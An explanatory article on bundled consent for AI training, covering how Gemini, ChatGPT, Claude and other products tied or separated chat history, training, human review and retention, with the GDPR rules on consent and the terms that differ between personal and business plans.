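# Consent to AI Training When Refusing Costs Features

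## What is bundled consent in an AI product?

Bundled consent is agreement to one use of data that a person must give to get or keep something else. Lawyers also call it coupled or conditional consent. In AI products, that use is usually *training use*, which means building or improving a company's models with people's conversations, files or code, as distinct from using that data to answer the current request. Bundled consent can arise with chatbots and with coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write and run code in a user's project and send some of it to a provider's servers.

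A paying subscriber to Gemini, Google's chatbot, complained about such a bundle on Google's forum for AI developers. The post, *Feature Request*, asks for a way to turn off model training while keeping the list of past conversations in the sidebar. Gemini had one switch for both, so opting out of training also kept new chats out of the history. The subscriber was concerned about researchers and developers on proprietary projects, who had to either let Google train on their unfinished work or lose the record of their chats. The post also points out that competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already let users keep their history without allowing training. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, later reported on 17 November that Google would give history and training separate settings within weeks.

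### Five functions behind one switch

A provider may be doing five different things with the same text under a switch of this kind, but the single label makes the switch look like one decision.

Saving history is the function that users notice. The provider stores each conversation under the account and lists it so the user can return to a draft or an unfinished debugging session. *Retention* is how long a provider stores data, whether or not it trains on that data. Google kept saved Gemini chats for 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* of October 2026, and users could change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit.

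Training on stored conversations takes a further step, in which the company copies them into a dataset and later adjusts the model to fit it. A provider can keep a stored conversation out of the dataset without changing what the user sees in the sidebar. ChatGPT users, for example, can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" and keep every saved chat, as OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains. A company must store a conversation at least briefly to train on it, but it can store one for years without training on it. Training is also much harder to reverse than storage, which alone is a fair reason to ask about it separately. Deleting a saved chat removes it from the list, but *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, points out that users of xAI's chatbot Grok who turn training off cannot get earlier data back out of the models.

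Human review means that employees or contractors read conversations, and it often feeds training. Google's reviewers, for example, read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which the models then learn from. But a provider could train by automatic means alone, or have people read chats only when it suspects abuse. Users may reasonably care more about training or more about review. Someone who doesn't mind a model learning from their chats may strongly object to a stranger reading about their divorce.

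Few products let a user act on that difference. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published documentation of 30 AI assistants and agent platforms. They found a way to opt out of training in 18 of 29 products, but a way to opt out of human review in only 6 of 30. They added human review to their classification only after the audit found controls for it. They recorded what companies document, which doesn't guarantee that the controls work. Judging by the on-screen warning reproduced in TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats*, a Gemini user who objected only to human review had to turn off the same setting that kept their history.

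Personalisation, which providers often call memory, uses a person's past chats to shape the answers that the same person gets. The software gives the model remembered facts along with the new question, without changing the model itself. OpenAI describes memory and training as "separate settings". Its temporary chats show that a provider can separate these functions, since they can draw on existing memories but add none, and they stay out of both the history and the training data. Memory does depend partly on history. Gemini builds its profile of a user from saved chats, and deleting a chat also removes it from personalisation. Keeping memory separate from training also takes ongoing work. The law professor Theodore Christakis warns that stored profiles create new training signals and new material for human reviewers (Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*).

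Even when the other functions are off, providers retain recent conversations for safety, so that they can detect fraud and abuse or recover from a system failure. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days. Google kept chats for 72 hours when the Gemini switch was off, and people could still review them for safety. Under the new settings, McNeal reports, Google will keep the chats of users who turn history off for around two months. Of the five functions, safety retention has the strongest case for being compulsory. It is also easy to separate from training, at least in principle, because chats kept to detect abuse need never enter a training dataset.

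Working products bear out most of this. ChatGPT once tied history to training much as Gemini did, until OpenAI split the two in April 2024; *Position* calls the earlier arrangement unnecessary. Microsoft has listed personalisation, model training, personalised advertising and an 18-month conversation history as separate matters for users of its Copilot assistant. (For the version of the app that it released in August 2026, Microsoft's *Privacy controls* covers memory, chat history and advertising but mentions no switch for training.)

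Even where the switches are separate, one switch can control two things. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared five chatbots and found that one provider stores conversations for 30 days if the user refuses training and for five years if the user agrees. Users can still delete a conversation earlier, but no setting lets them agree to training and keep the 30-day limit.

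### Why providers want the conversations

Language models have improved largely because developers trained them on more text, but new text is running short. Developers have already scraped most of the English-language web, and more and more sites block scrapers. Some developers now pay publishers for licences. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this shortage and competition for market share push companies towards using the text their customers type. The paper covers the policies of six large American developers, all of which appeared to train on chats by default.

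Unlike web pages, conversations record what people ask an AI for and often whether the answer helped, since the user may rephrase, complain, or take the draft and leave. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI now lists Codex, its coding agent, alongside ChatGPT among the services whose content it may train on. Coding sessions are probably even richer training data, because they record the programmer's goal, the agent's edits, the test results, and whether the programmer kept the change, while finished code on a public website shows only what was kept.

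Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a given batch of chats improves a model, since companies publish little about their training data. But providers have a clear incentive to collect chats for training, and therefore to make refusal inconvenient. This does not prove that any particular bundle had that purpose, because an engineering team that built one storage system with one switch would have produced the same screen.

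### Four forms of bundle

What a person gives up by refusing varies, and the differences matter both in law and in fairness.

In the simplest form of bundled consent, a user who refuses training loses a feature. Gemini's former switch worked this way. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of what people write on social media about harm from AI, includes a complaint about a similar bundle. The commenter wrote that they had just learned that using a certain email feature meant letting the provider train language models on all of their emails. The comment shows how one user understood the offer, but it doesn't establish what the provider's terms were. How much a user loses by refusing depends on how they use the product. Someone who never rereads old chats loses almost nothing when the history goes, while the Gemini subscriber would have lost the context of a running project, which may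 be most of what the subscription was for.

In another form of bundled consent, users must buy a more expensive plan to refuse training. Providers commonly distinguish *consumer plans*, which are free or paid plans for individuals, from *business plans*, which are covered by a contract with an organisation. OpenAI trains on data from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns the setting off, and by default does not train on data from its Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces. People on the free plan can refuse at no charge, so this difference alone does not bundle consent. Consent is bundled when the cheaper plan has no way to refuse and users must pay more for privacy. King and colleagues found that some developers gave their chatbot users no way to refuse. European regulators use the term *consent or pay* for a choice between agreeing to a data use and paying a fee to avoid it.

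A provider can also reward agreement, so that customers who refuse lose a discount or a free allowance. Suppose one company charges 20 euros a month for a coding agent, or 15 for customers who let it train on their sessions. Another charges 15 and adds 5 for customers who refuse. The prices are the same, but whether the two offers are equally fair depends on what customers paid before. If everyone paid 20, those who refuse pay the same as before, but if everyone paid 15, they now pay 5 euros more to refuse, which used to be free. The earlier price is often unclear, and a new product has none, so its provider can call the same gap a discount or a surcharge.

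Finally, refusal may mean not using the product at all. OpenAI runs Trusted Access programmes for more sensitive work, including Daybreak Blue. During Daybreak sessions on a personal account, it may train on the content even when the user has switched training off, though the setting still applies outside those sessions. OpenAI says it needs this training to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. That purpose is more sympathetic than general product improvement and may well justify the rule, but a user who objects to training on Daybreak work still has no setting to change and can only stay out of the programme.

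### What counts as consent

European Union law sets a stricter standard for consent than everyday speech, in which a person can consent by saying yes or by carrying on. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has a near-copy in United Kingdom law, governs the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It sets five conditions for consent. The person must be free to refuse without suffering for it. The agreement must be specific, so that agreeing to saved history does not also mean agreeing to training. The person must be informed about who wants the data and for what purpose. The agreement must be unambiguous, which requires a positive act such as ticking an empty box. The person must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

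When a single switch controls history, training and review, users can't agree to one and refuse the others, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that consent be specific. Their consent also may not be freely given, because refusing means losing a feature, though not every such loss makes consent invalid.

Bundling differs from a *dark pattern* (EU texts prefer "deceptive design pattern"), which is an interface design that steers or misleads people into choices they would not otherwise make. In privacy settings, dark patterns may lead people to disclose information unintentionally or obstruct them when they try to withdraw consent, according to the review of earlier research in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026). The two faults often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, a screen may state in large type that users who refuse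 training will lose their history. The screen doesn't mislead them, but they still have to accept training to keep their history.

The default also matters. An *opt-out* setting allows training unless the user refuses, while an *opt-in* setting allows it only if the user agrees. Gemini's old switch was an opt-out for adults because it was on by default. Under the new settings, training is off by default, so it is an opt-in. Only an opt-in can produce consent as the GDPR defines it, because a person who never found an opt-out setting has done nothing to express agreement.

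A provider that trains on Europeans' chats by default must therefore be relying on something other than consent. The GDPR allows this. Every use of personal data needs a *legal basis*, and consent is only one of the six listed in Article 6. Another is *legitimate interests*, which can permit a use without consent if it is necessary for a lawful interest and the person's rights do not outweigh that interest. Google's October 2026 notice relied on both within the same app. It cited legitimate interests for improving its models with Gemini chats, and consent for improving its services with audio and video recordings, a setting that was off unless the user turned it on. So by Google's own account, it asked a user in Paris to consent to the use of recordings but never to training on typed chats.

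## What have users lost by refusing training?

ChatGPT's users got their first switch for training on 25 April 2023, about five months after the chatbot's launch. OpenAI labelled it "Chat history & training", and the label was accurate. While the switch was off, OpenAI did not train on new conversations, and those conversations did not appear in the sidebar either. The company kept them for 30 days in case it needed to check them for abuse, then deleted them. (Italy's data protection authority had halted ChatGPT in that country at the end of March, and the service returned there three days after the switch appeared.)

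People who refused training lost the record of their own work. A student using ChatGPT for a statistics course could stop OpenAI from learning from the questions, but then could not reopen last month's explanation of standard errors. The refusal also applied only to the browser in which the user made it, so someone who opted out on a laptop had to opt out again on a phone.

OpenAI also had a less visible web form on which people could ask it not to train on their content, and those who filled it in kept their history. In practice, then, people lost their history if they refused through the settings menu, where most people would look for the choice.

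In April 2024 OpenAI separated the training setting from chat history, so users could refuse training and still keep their history. At about the same time it introduced temporary chats, for conversations that a user doesn't want in the sidebar. The old control had tied the two settings together, which suited people who wanted no trace of a conversation on a shared computer but not those who wanted to keep everything without contributing it to a model.

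### Gemini's "Keep activity"

Google kept its own version of the bundle for another two and a half years. The setting, first called Gemini Apps Activity, was on by default for adults with personal accounts, according to Google's help pages. Google renamed it Keep activity in 2025, and AndroidGuys reported that it would stay off for people who had already turned it off.

On 4 September 2026, Google began removing Google Assistant, its older voice assistant, from Android phones. Notebookcheck's *Google Gemini keeps reviewed chats for three years* reports that phones that made the change opened Gemini instead, with Keep activity already on. Many of these users had presumably relied on their phones for tasks like setting timers and had never sought out a chatbot.

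Google apparently applied the same rules on training and human review to free and paid Gemini plans. The anoni.net community (2026) inferred this in *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* after checking Google's help pages on 8 November and finding that the passages on these topics did not distinguish between the plans.

When Keep activity was on, Google saved users' typed questions, uploaded files, shared screens, transcripts of spoken conversations, information from websites they visited with Gemini, and their general location. Google could train its models on this material and on chats that users had imported from other AI platforms.

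When the setting was off, Gemini saved no new chats. It could still use the last 24 hours of a chat as context, but a person who returned to a project after a long weekend had to explain it again. Gems, which are versions of Gemini that users customise for a recurring job, stayed in the account, but conversations with them did not.

People who refused also lost most of their connected apps, which let Gemini look things up in other services, such as a booking confirmation in someone's email. With Keep activity off, Gemini could not reach Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Docs and Calendar. The anoni.net community found five connections that still worked: phone calls, text messages, WhatsApp, basic control of the device, and Gemini Notebook, which stores source files for a user's notebooks. On a smartwatch, Google withdrew calling and messaging too.

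The losses were once greater. 9to5Google reported that before July 2025, people who turned the setting off could not use Gemini to call a contact, send a text, set an alarm or control music. Google began to lift that restriction on 7 July 2025, while preparing to replace Google Assistant with Gemini. Retiring Assistant would have been hard if people could set an alarm by voice only by letting Google keep the request and learn from it.

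In other respects, refusing training came to mean giving up more, because Google added functions that worked only with Keep activity on. With that setting on, Gemini can carry out tasks through a remote browser, which can visit websites and sign in to them for the user, and a remote computer, on which it runs code and saves files. By October 2026, someone who objected to training could still ask Gemini which of ten shops had the cheapest printer, but could not have it go through the shops' websites in a remote browser and fill in the order form. People who had turned the setting off before Google added these functions could not use them either, though they had made no new choice.

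Agent features also increased the amount of data people handed over when they agreed to training. When Gemini operated apps on an Android phone, for example to book a taxi, it took screenshots. If the "Keep activity" setting was on, trained reviewers looked at screenshots and Google used them to improve its services. Google warned users not to type login or payment details into their chats.

### What Google kept after a refusal

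After a user refused, Google still kept new chats for 72 hours, and human reviewers could still read some of them for safety. The year before, Google had told Engadget that with the setting off, chats "are not being reviewed or used to improve AI models", as quoted in HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection*. That statement is consistent with Google's later notice only if "reviewed" meant reviewed to improve the models, but many readers would have taken it to mean that nobody read the chats at all.

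Feedback was the main exception to the promise not to train. Suppose a woman had turned Keep activity off, uploaded a letter from her tax office, and received a useless answer. If she sent Google feedback on that answer, Google collected her comment and the last 24 hours of her chats, including the letter, any other files, and any data from connected apps. Specially trained teams reviewed the material, and Google could use it to develop its products and machine-learning technologies. Google kept the reviewed material for up to three years.

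People who had given up their chat history to avoid training could undo that refusal for a whole day's conversations by sending a single complaint. An engineer does need to see the question to fix a bad answer, but most complaints don't require a full day of chats, and sending feedback feels like commenting on one reply.

The three-year period also applied to chats that reviewers had read while Keep activity was on. Google disconnected these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and kept them with related details such as language, device type and location. Deleting the saved history did not delete these copies because they were no longer linked to the account. Disconnecting the chats protects people against a reviewer who looks up their account, but the anoni.net community infers that it does less for anyone who typed their own name and address into the chat,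 which seems right.

Refusing training mainly affected future chats. Google promised not to train on chats that people had after they turned the setting off. According to the anoni.net community, Google's privacy pages did not address what happened to older chats, including those it had already used. Google also stated that Gemini's settings did not control its processing of chats into anonymised data for improving its services. It did not explain how this was consistent with its promise not to use future chats to improve its AI models.

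People who wanted to leave Keep activity on could refuse training for a single conversation by opening a temporary chat. Engadget's *Gemini will remember more (or less) of what you say* compared the feature, which Google introduced in August 2025, to a browser's incognito mode. Google did not train on these chats and at that time kept them for up to 72 hours. Using a temporary chat did not affect the user's other conversations, but within it the user lost much the same features as with the setting off. The user could not reopen the chat after leaving it, and had no Gems, no personalised answers and no connected apps that depended on Keep activity. Users also could not send feedback from a temporary chat, so the feedback exception could not apply.

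Employees at some organisations could keep a Gemini chat history without contributing to training, well before Google offered individuals the same option. Google gave administrators of Workspace accounts a setting for conversation history, on by default, with chats kept for 18 months (Google, 2025). If an administrator turned it off, Google still saved chats for up to 72 hours. On qualifying Workspace editions, Google did not train on customers' chats without the organisation's permission.

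### The separation of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, a Hacker News post about Google training on paying subscribers' chats set off a new round of discussion. On 16 November, Google announced that it would split the Keep activity setting in two. Aubard (2026), in *Vos conversations Gemini ne doivent plus forcément servir à entraîner l’IA*, reported that the change would reach users worldwide over the following weeks. The article also reported that the instructions covered personal accounts, while administrators would still control work and school accounts.

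Under the new arrangement, one setting controls whether Google saves a user's chats and for how long. Another controls whether it may train generative models on chat text and uploads. In McNeal's instructions, both are under a heading called History, where the user ticks one box for chat content and a separate box for audio, video and shared screens. Users can still shorten the storage period or delete chats by hand.

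Gemini's new history and training settings both copy the user's old Keep activity setting, according to Google's message to users as described in iMagazine's *Google zmienia zasady prywatności w Gemini* (2026). Both start on if Keep activity is on when the change reaches an account, and otherwise both start off. McNeal also reports that both are off by default, but that can't be true of everyone. In a similar Ukrainian report, *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин*, Сизов (2026) writes that both settings start off for people who had turned Keep activity off, and that history stays on for the rest, who can decide about training separately.

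The Keep activity setting was on by default for adults, so an adult who never changed it starts with training on. Training is off by default only for people who had already refused, and perhaps for those who open a new account. Everyone else still has to opt out, although doing so no longer means losing their history. This seems to apply in Europe too, since Google announced a worldwide change and iMagazine, which writes for readers in Poland, describes the copying of old settings.

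The copying matters because the old switch didn't record what people thought about training. If the Gemini subscriber who complained on Google's developer forum reluctantly left Keep activity on to keep the history, Google now carries that decision over as a yes to both history and training. iMagazine advises people in this position to check their settings once the change arrives. Google could have asked each of them again, or carried over only the history setting and started with training off. Either would probably have reduced the data it could train on.

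People who had refused training under the old system are worse off in one respect, because Google will now keep their chats for about two months instead of 72 hours. The longer period also applies to temporary chats. Сизов notes that Anthropic keeps equivalent Claude chats for 30 days by default, which is also OpenAI's usual limit, though both may keep some data longer for legal or safety reasons.

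Google presented the longer retention period as a safety measure as AI systems become more capable. According to Сизов, it did not answer questions about what prompted the change or whether it would alter how people access or review the chats. Google still does not train on temporary chats, so only retention has changed. But people who turned Keep activity off because they wanted Google to hold as little as possible have lost most of the short retention that came with refusing. They have gained nothing from the new training switch, which was in effect already off for them.

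The four November reports cover history and training but don't mention connected apps or remote tasks, so they leave unclear which of Google's new settings these functions require. If they require history, users can refuse training and still have Gemini search their email or work through a website, and only people who want no saved record will go without. If they require the training setting, users who refuse training will still lose the most valuable features of the old combined setting.

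### The matching control for Search

Google announced a similar separation for its search engine two weeks later. The summary of Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026), dated 30 November, describes a setting for people who want to keep their Search, Maps and Shopping history but opt out of AI training. According to DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, Search Services History is one of two new controls that Google created by dividing its older activity settings.

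Google can save more than typed searches. If a user photographs a rash and asks Google Lens, Google's image search tool, what it is, or asks a question aloud, Google can keep the photograph or recording in the user's history. According to DeleteMe, users could already turn off the saving of such media while keeping the rest of their history. BGR's *Google Is Using Your Search Data To Train AI* had described these settings as a way for Google to gather training data from products well beyond the Gemini app.

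DeleteMe also reports that people who had the older Web & App Activity setting turned on found Search services history on as well. Google had therefore applied users' earlier choices to a new setting in Search before it did so in Gemini.

Google's new training control will take months to reach every account. Kowalski (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Google Now Lets You Keep Search History but Stop AI Training*, that the control applies only to future activity and that Google had not said whether it would be on or off by default. It also has no effect on Gemini. Someone who wants to keep their Search and Gemini histories but contribute neither to training has to find two separate settings, and may have to check back later for the new one.

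### Smart speakers and free messages

Google also ties saved history to AI training in Gemini for Home, which answers spoken requests through household devices. A setting called Home History saves those requests for 18 months by default. While it is on, Google uses the activity to develop its services, including by training generative AI models, according to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. Users can turn the setting off at any time, but they then give up the saved record. Voice recordings have a separate setting, as they do in the Gemini app.

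In March 2025, Amazon withdrew a privacy setting from some of its Echo speakers, which run the voice assistant Alexa. With "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" on, the speaker converted speech to text itself and sent Amazon only the text. Amazon told customers who used the setting by email that it would end on 28 March, explaining that Alexa's new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud. The setting had been available only on three models, to US customers who used Alexa in English.

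Amazon moved these customers to another setting, "Don't save recordings", under which it receives the audio of each request and deletes it after processing. People who refuse to let Amazon save their recordings also lose Alexa's Voice ID, which recognises which member of a household is speaking so that, for example, a question about today's appointments brings up the right calendar. The change affected whether Amazon receives speech, and Voice ID depends on whether Amazon stores it. Neither is training in itself, but recordings that never leave the device cannot end up in a training dataset, and after 28 March Alexa's users no longer had that protection.

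In other products, people who refuse get less of the service instead of losing a feature. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Free users could turn the ads off by accepting fewer free messages a day, or they could pay for a plan without ads. Free users of ChatGPT can refuse training without losing any messages, but a company that counts messages could use the same method for training, lowering the limit by any amount for people who refuse without removing a feature.

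| Product | What the company tied together | What refusal cost | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, "Chat history & training" (April 2023) | Saved chats and training | New chats missing from the sidebar, unless the user found the separate form | Separate switches since April 2024 |
| Gemini app, Keep activity | Saved chats, Workspace and other connected apps, remote tasks, and training | All of those functions; phone, messaging and device controls too until July 2025 | Google is separating history from training worldwide; old settings carry over; about two months' retention with history off |
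| Google Search services history | Saved Search, Maps and Shopping history, and training | The saved history | Google announced a separate training control on 30 November 2026; it will arrive over several months and cover future activity only |
| Gemini for Home, Home History | Saved household requests and training | The saved record of requests | One setting for both; a separate setting for voice recordings |
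| Alexa on Echo speakers | Voice ID and the storage of recordings | Voice ID | Amazon ended the option to keep audio on the device on 28 March 2025; customers can still refuse storage |
| ChatGPT free plan, advertising test | Advertisements and the full allowance of free messages | Fewer free messages a day | US test began in February 2026; refusing training carries no such cost |

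## What control do free, paid and business users have today?

Once Google's new settings arrive, personal users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude will be able to refuse training without losing their chat history. The three companies still differ in how they treat old chats, how long they store text and what exceptions they make.

The table gives their terms for adults with personal accounts as of early December 2026. The storage periods come mainly from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's October notice, which Google partly changed in its November announcement.

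| Provider and plans | Does training happen by default? | Where the setting is | Does refusing cover past chats? | Retention with training on | Retention with training off | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Settings, then Data controls | No, only new conversations | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | The same | Rating an answer can release the whole conversation for training; longer storage for security or legal reasons |
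| Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro and Max | The user has to choose | Privacy settings | Yes, for future training | Up to 5 years in de-identified form | 30 days | Flagged chats for up to 2 years and their safety scores for up to 7; feedback for 5 years |
| Google: Gemini, free and paid | Yes, unless the user had already turned Keep activity off | Settings, then History | Google promises this only for future chats | 18 months by default | The same with history on; about two months with history off | Feedback can release the last 24 hours of chats; reviewers may read chats for safety; copies they have read last up to 3 years |

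Paying for a personal plan does not change the training defaults. OpenAI turns training on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users, and Anthropic asks Free, Pro and Max users the same question about training. Google apparently does not distinguish between free and paid Gemini users either. Subscribers get more use or better models, but they accept the same consumer terms as free users.

Controls vary more among other companies. xAI also separates its training control from chat history. Microsoft's current privacy page for Copilot mentions no training control, and Meta appeared to train on chats by default when King and colleagues reviewed its policies.

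### What a refusal covers

Turning training off in ChatGPT keeps only new conversations out of it. OpenAI does not promise to exclude chats already in the account, and archiving them does not exclude them. Users can delete these chats, but OpenAI may keep a deleted chat that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. This exception may well cover copies it has prepared for training. A document saved to ChatGPT's Library also stays there after the user deletes the chat it came from.

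Anthropic's rule is better for people who change their minds. When a Claude user turns training off, Anthropic stops using both old and new chats for future training. It does not remove those chats from training runs already in progress or from finished models, which would be far harder. Anthropic's promise shows that a company can apply a refusal to text it already holds, so OpenAI's narrower rule looks like a choice.

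Agreeing to training can also cover data from before the user agreed. When Gemini users let Google train on their audio and video recordings, Google may use recordings already stored in the account as well as new ones. If they later turn the setting off, Google promises only that it won't train on future recordings. With Anthropic, by contrast, agreeing covers only new chats and old ones that the user resumes. But it is easy to include an old chat by accident, because adding one question to a conversation from two years ago brings that conversation under the new setting.

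In all three products, giving feedback weakens a user's refusal of training. A ChatGPT user with training off might discuss an illness in one conversation for months. If they click thumbs-down on a single bad answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google's exception for feedback covers a day of chats, and Anthropic keeps the data associated with feedback for five years. Anyone with good reason to refuse training is probably better off not rating answers.

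A parent or guardian may manage the training setting for a teenager's linked ChatGPT account. People who use ChatGPT without signing in can turn training off, but OpenAI saves that choice only in the browser they used, so they have to repeat it on another device.

### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of personal accounts whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to accept the new terms and decide. After that date they had to choose before they could go on using Claude. New users chose when they signed up. They could all refuse and keep the service, so Anthropic forced people to answer but did not force them to agree. (A pop-up can still favour one answer through its design.)

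Users who agreed to training also had to accept that their chats would be stored for five years instead of 30 days, which is the bundle Christakis described. The longer period applied to new and resumed chats, and Anthropic said it would support model development and safety work.

The 30-day and five-year periods measure different things. Claude users keep their saved chats until they delete them, whether or not they allow training, and Anthropic then clears a deleted chat from its back-end systems within 30 days. The 30-day period therefore seems to run from deletion rather than from the date of the chat. The five-year period applies to de-identified copies in Anthropic's training systems. If a user deletes the original chat, Anthropic will not train future models on it, but the company does not say clearly whether it erases the de-identified copy at the same time.

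This bundle pushes people towards agreement less than Gemini's old one did, because those who refuse lose nothing. There is also some reason for the long period, since a developer builds training datasets well before it releases a model and may reuse them for later ones, and researchers investigating a fault may need to find the text that caused it. But five years is a long time in an industry where Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. A one-year or two-year option would probably have met most of the need.

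The 2025 change did not affect business customers, because it excluded Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and the *API*, the interface through which developers' own software sends text to a model. The exclusion also covered customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

### Why business plans start from the opposite default

Business customers usually have to opt in to training, whereas most personal users have to opt out. OpenAI stopped training on API customers' data by default on 1 March 2023, almost two months before it gave ChatGPT users their first switch for turning training off.

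| Provider and plans | Does training happen by default? | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | No | Saved chats stay until a user deletes them or the organisation's policy removes them |
| OpenAI: API | No | Logs for detecting abuse; some features store more |
| Anthropic: Claude for Work and Enterprise | No | Saved chats stay until a user deletes them or the organisation's policy removes them |
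| Anthropic: Claude API | No | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Google: Gemini in qualifying Workspace editions | No | 18 months by default |

Legal roles explain much of the difference. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the *controller*. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a *processor* and must follow the controller's instructions. When a law firm uses Claude through the API to summarise letters from clients, the firm is normally the controller and Anthropic the processor. If Anthropic trained a model on those letters for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal basis. With a personal account, no organisation sits between the user and the provider, so the provider writes the terms and decides, within the law, what to do with the chats.

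Commercial pressure also discourages providers from training on business data by default. A law firm owes its clients confidentiality and could hardly buy a tool that learned from their letters, and banks and hospitals have similar duties. A provider that trained on their data by default would lose these customers and gain little data from them. A personal subscriber who dislikes the default can only change the setting or leave.

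Business plans protect the organisation from the provider, but they do not necessarily give employees much control. In June 2026, Google gave Workspace administrators the power to decide whether staff may delete their Gemini conversations or use temporary chats (Google, *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations*, 2026). An employee whose administrator forbids both cannot remove an embarrassing question from the record, although anyone with a free personal account can.

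Organisations may also store far more than the provider needs. Anthropic's Compliance API gives an organisation records of how its staff use Claude. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, these include transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, which are kept for six years unless the organisation sets another period. The transcripts are not used to train models without the organisation's permission, but a manager could presumably read them years later.

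The exceptions for safety and feedback are almost the same for business plans as for personal ones. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limits as the consumer terms: two years for flagged content, seven for safety scores and five for feedback.

### Zero data retention

Even if a provider promises not to train on a user's text, the text is still on its servers, where a hacker might steal it or a court might demand it. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI told users that the order did not change whether it trained on their chats, which was true but did not help people who had counted on their chats being deleted.

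Some business customers ask for *zero data retention*, which means the provider does not store prompts or answers after responding. This makes a promise not to train on customer data much easier to trust, because the provider has no stored text to train on. Anthropic arranges it through its sales team, separately for each organisation, and does not offer it on any free or paid personal plan.

Zero data retention is narrower than its name suggests, even for organisations that have it. Anthropic's version covers ordinary API requests and Claude Code, its coding agent, when a business connects it through the API. It does not cover the chat interface in Claude's Team and Enterprise plans or the console where developers test prompts. Other companies' tools that connect to Claude have their own rules. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session as a breach of its usage policy, Anthropic may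 keep the text for up to two years despite the agreement.

Developers can also lose the protection of a zero data retention agreement without noticing. Suppose an insurer with such an agreement sends claim letters to Claude one at a time, and Anthropic stores none of them. If a developer then switches to batch processing, which suits large jobs, Anthropic stores that data for 29 days. Files uploaded through a separate feature are kept until they expire or someone deletes them. Anthropic treats the use of such features as the customer's choice to exclude that data from the agreement, and its software does not block the request. For accounts set up to handle American health records, the software rejects most requests that use a feature outside the agreed protections. Anthropic could offer a similar block to customers with zero data retention, and many would surely want it.

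Customers who have not arranged zero data retention may struggle to work out what Anthropic stores. Anthropic tells business customers that it deletes API text within 30 days, with exceptions. Its developer documentation states that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models. These statements can both be true, since immediate deletion also falls within 30 days, but customers have to compare the two pages to see this.

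### Safety retention and the power of large buyers

Anthropic's most capable models are exempt from that default. Since 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has required customers to let it store text sent to these models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both designated in November. Organisations with zero data retention could keep using older models, but their requests to Fable 5 returned an error until they agreed to the storage.

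This was also a bundle, although it concerned retention, not training. Businesses had to give up a protection they had negotiated to get the best model. Anthropic softened the choice by letting them accept storage in a single workspace (a separate area within an organisation's account) and keep zero data retention in the others. People on personal plans noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

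The safety argument for retention is serious. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one succeeds, and each version may look harmless alone. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only when automated systems compare many requests. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can see it through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and the system logs each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

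Many businesses refused anyway. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft was among the companies that restricted their staff's use of the new models. Willing's claim that storage would have violated the GDPR is too sweeping, because the regulation allows companies to keep personal data for as long as a legitimate purpose requires. The businesses' practical objections are more convincing, since adding another company that stores their data meant telling all their customers, rewriting contracts and meeting internal rules on audits.

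Within three months, Anthropic announced a different system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits more than 100 customers with helping to shape it, including a group of security chiefs at the largest American banks. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for serious misuse across a rolling window of requests and send warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. OpenAI had announced a system in August for monitoring safety without retaining customers' prompts.

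Willing's headline overstates how far Anthropic retreated. In November, 30-day retention was still the default for all six models. Anthropic offered zero data retention on the Fable models only to eligible customers, for their own internal business use. The offer was for a limited time while Anthropic introduced the new system, and the company reserved the right to withdraw the offer.

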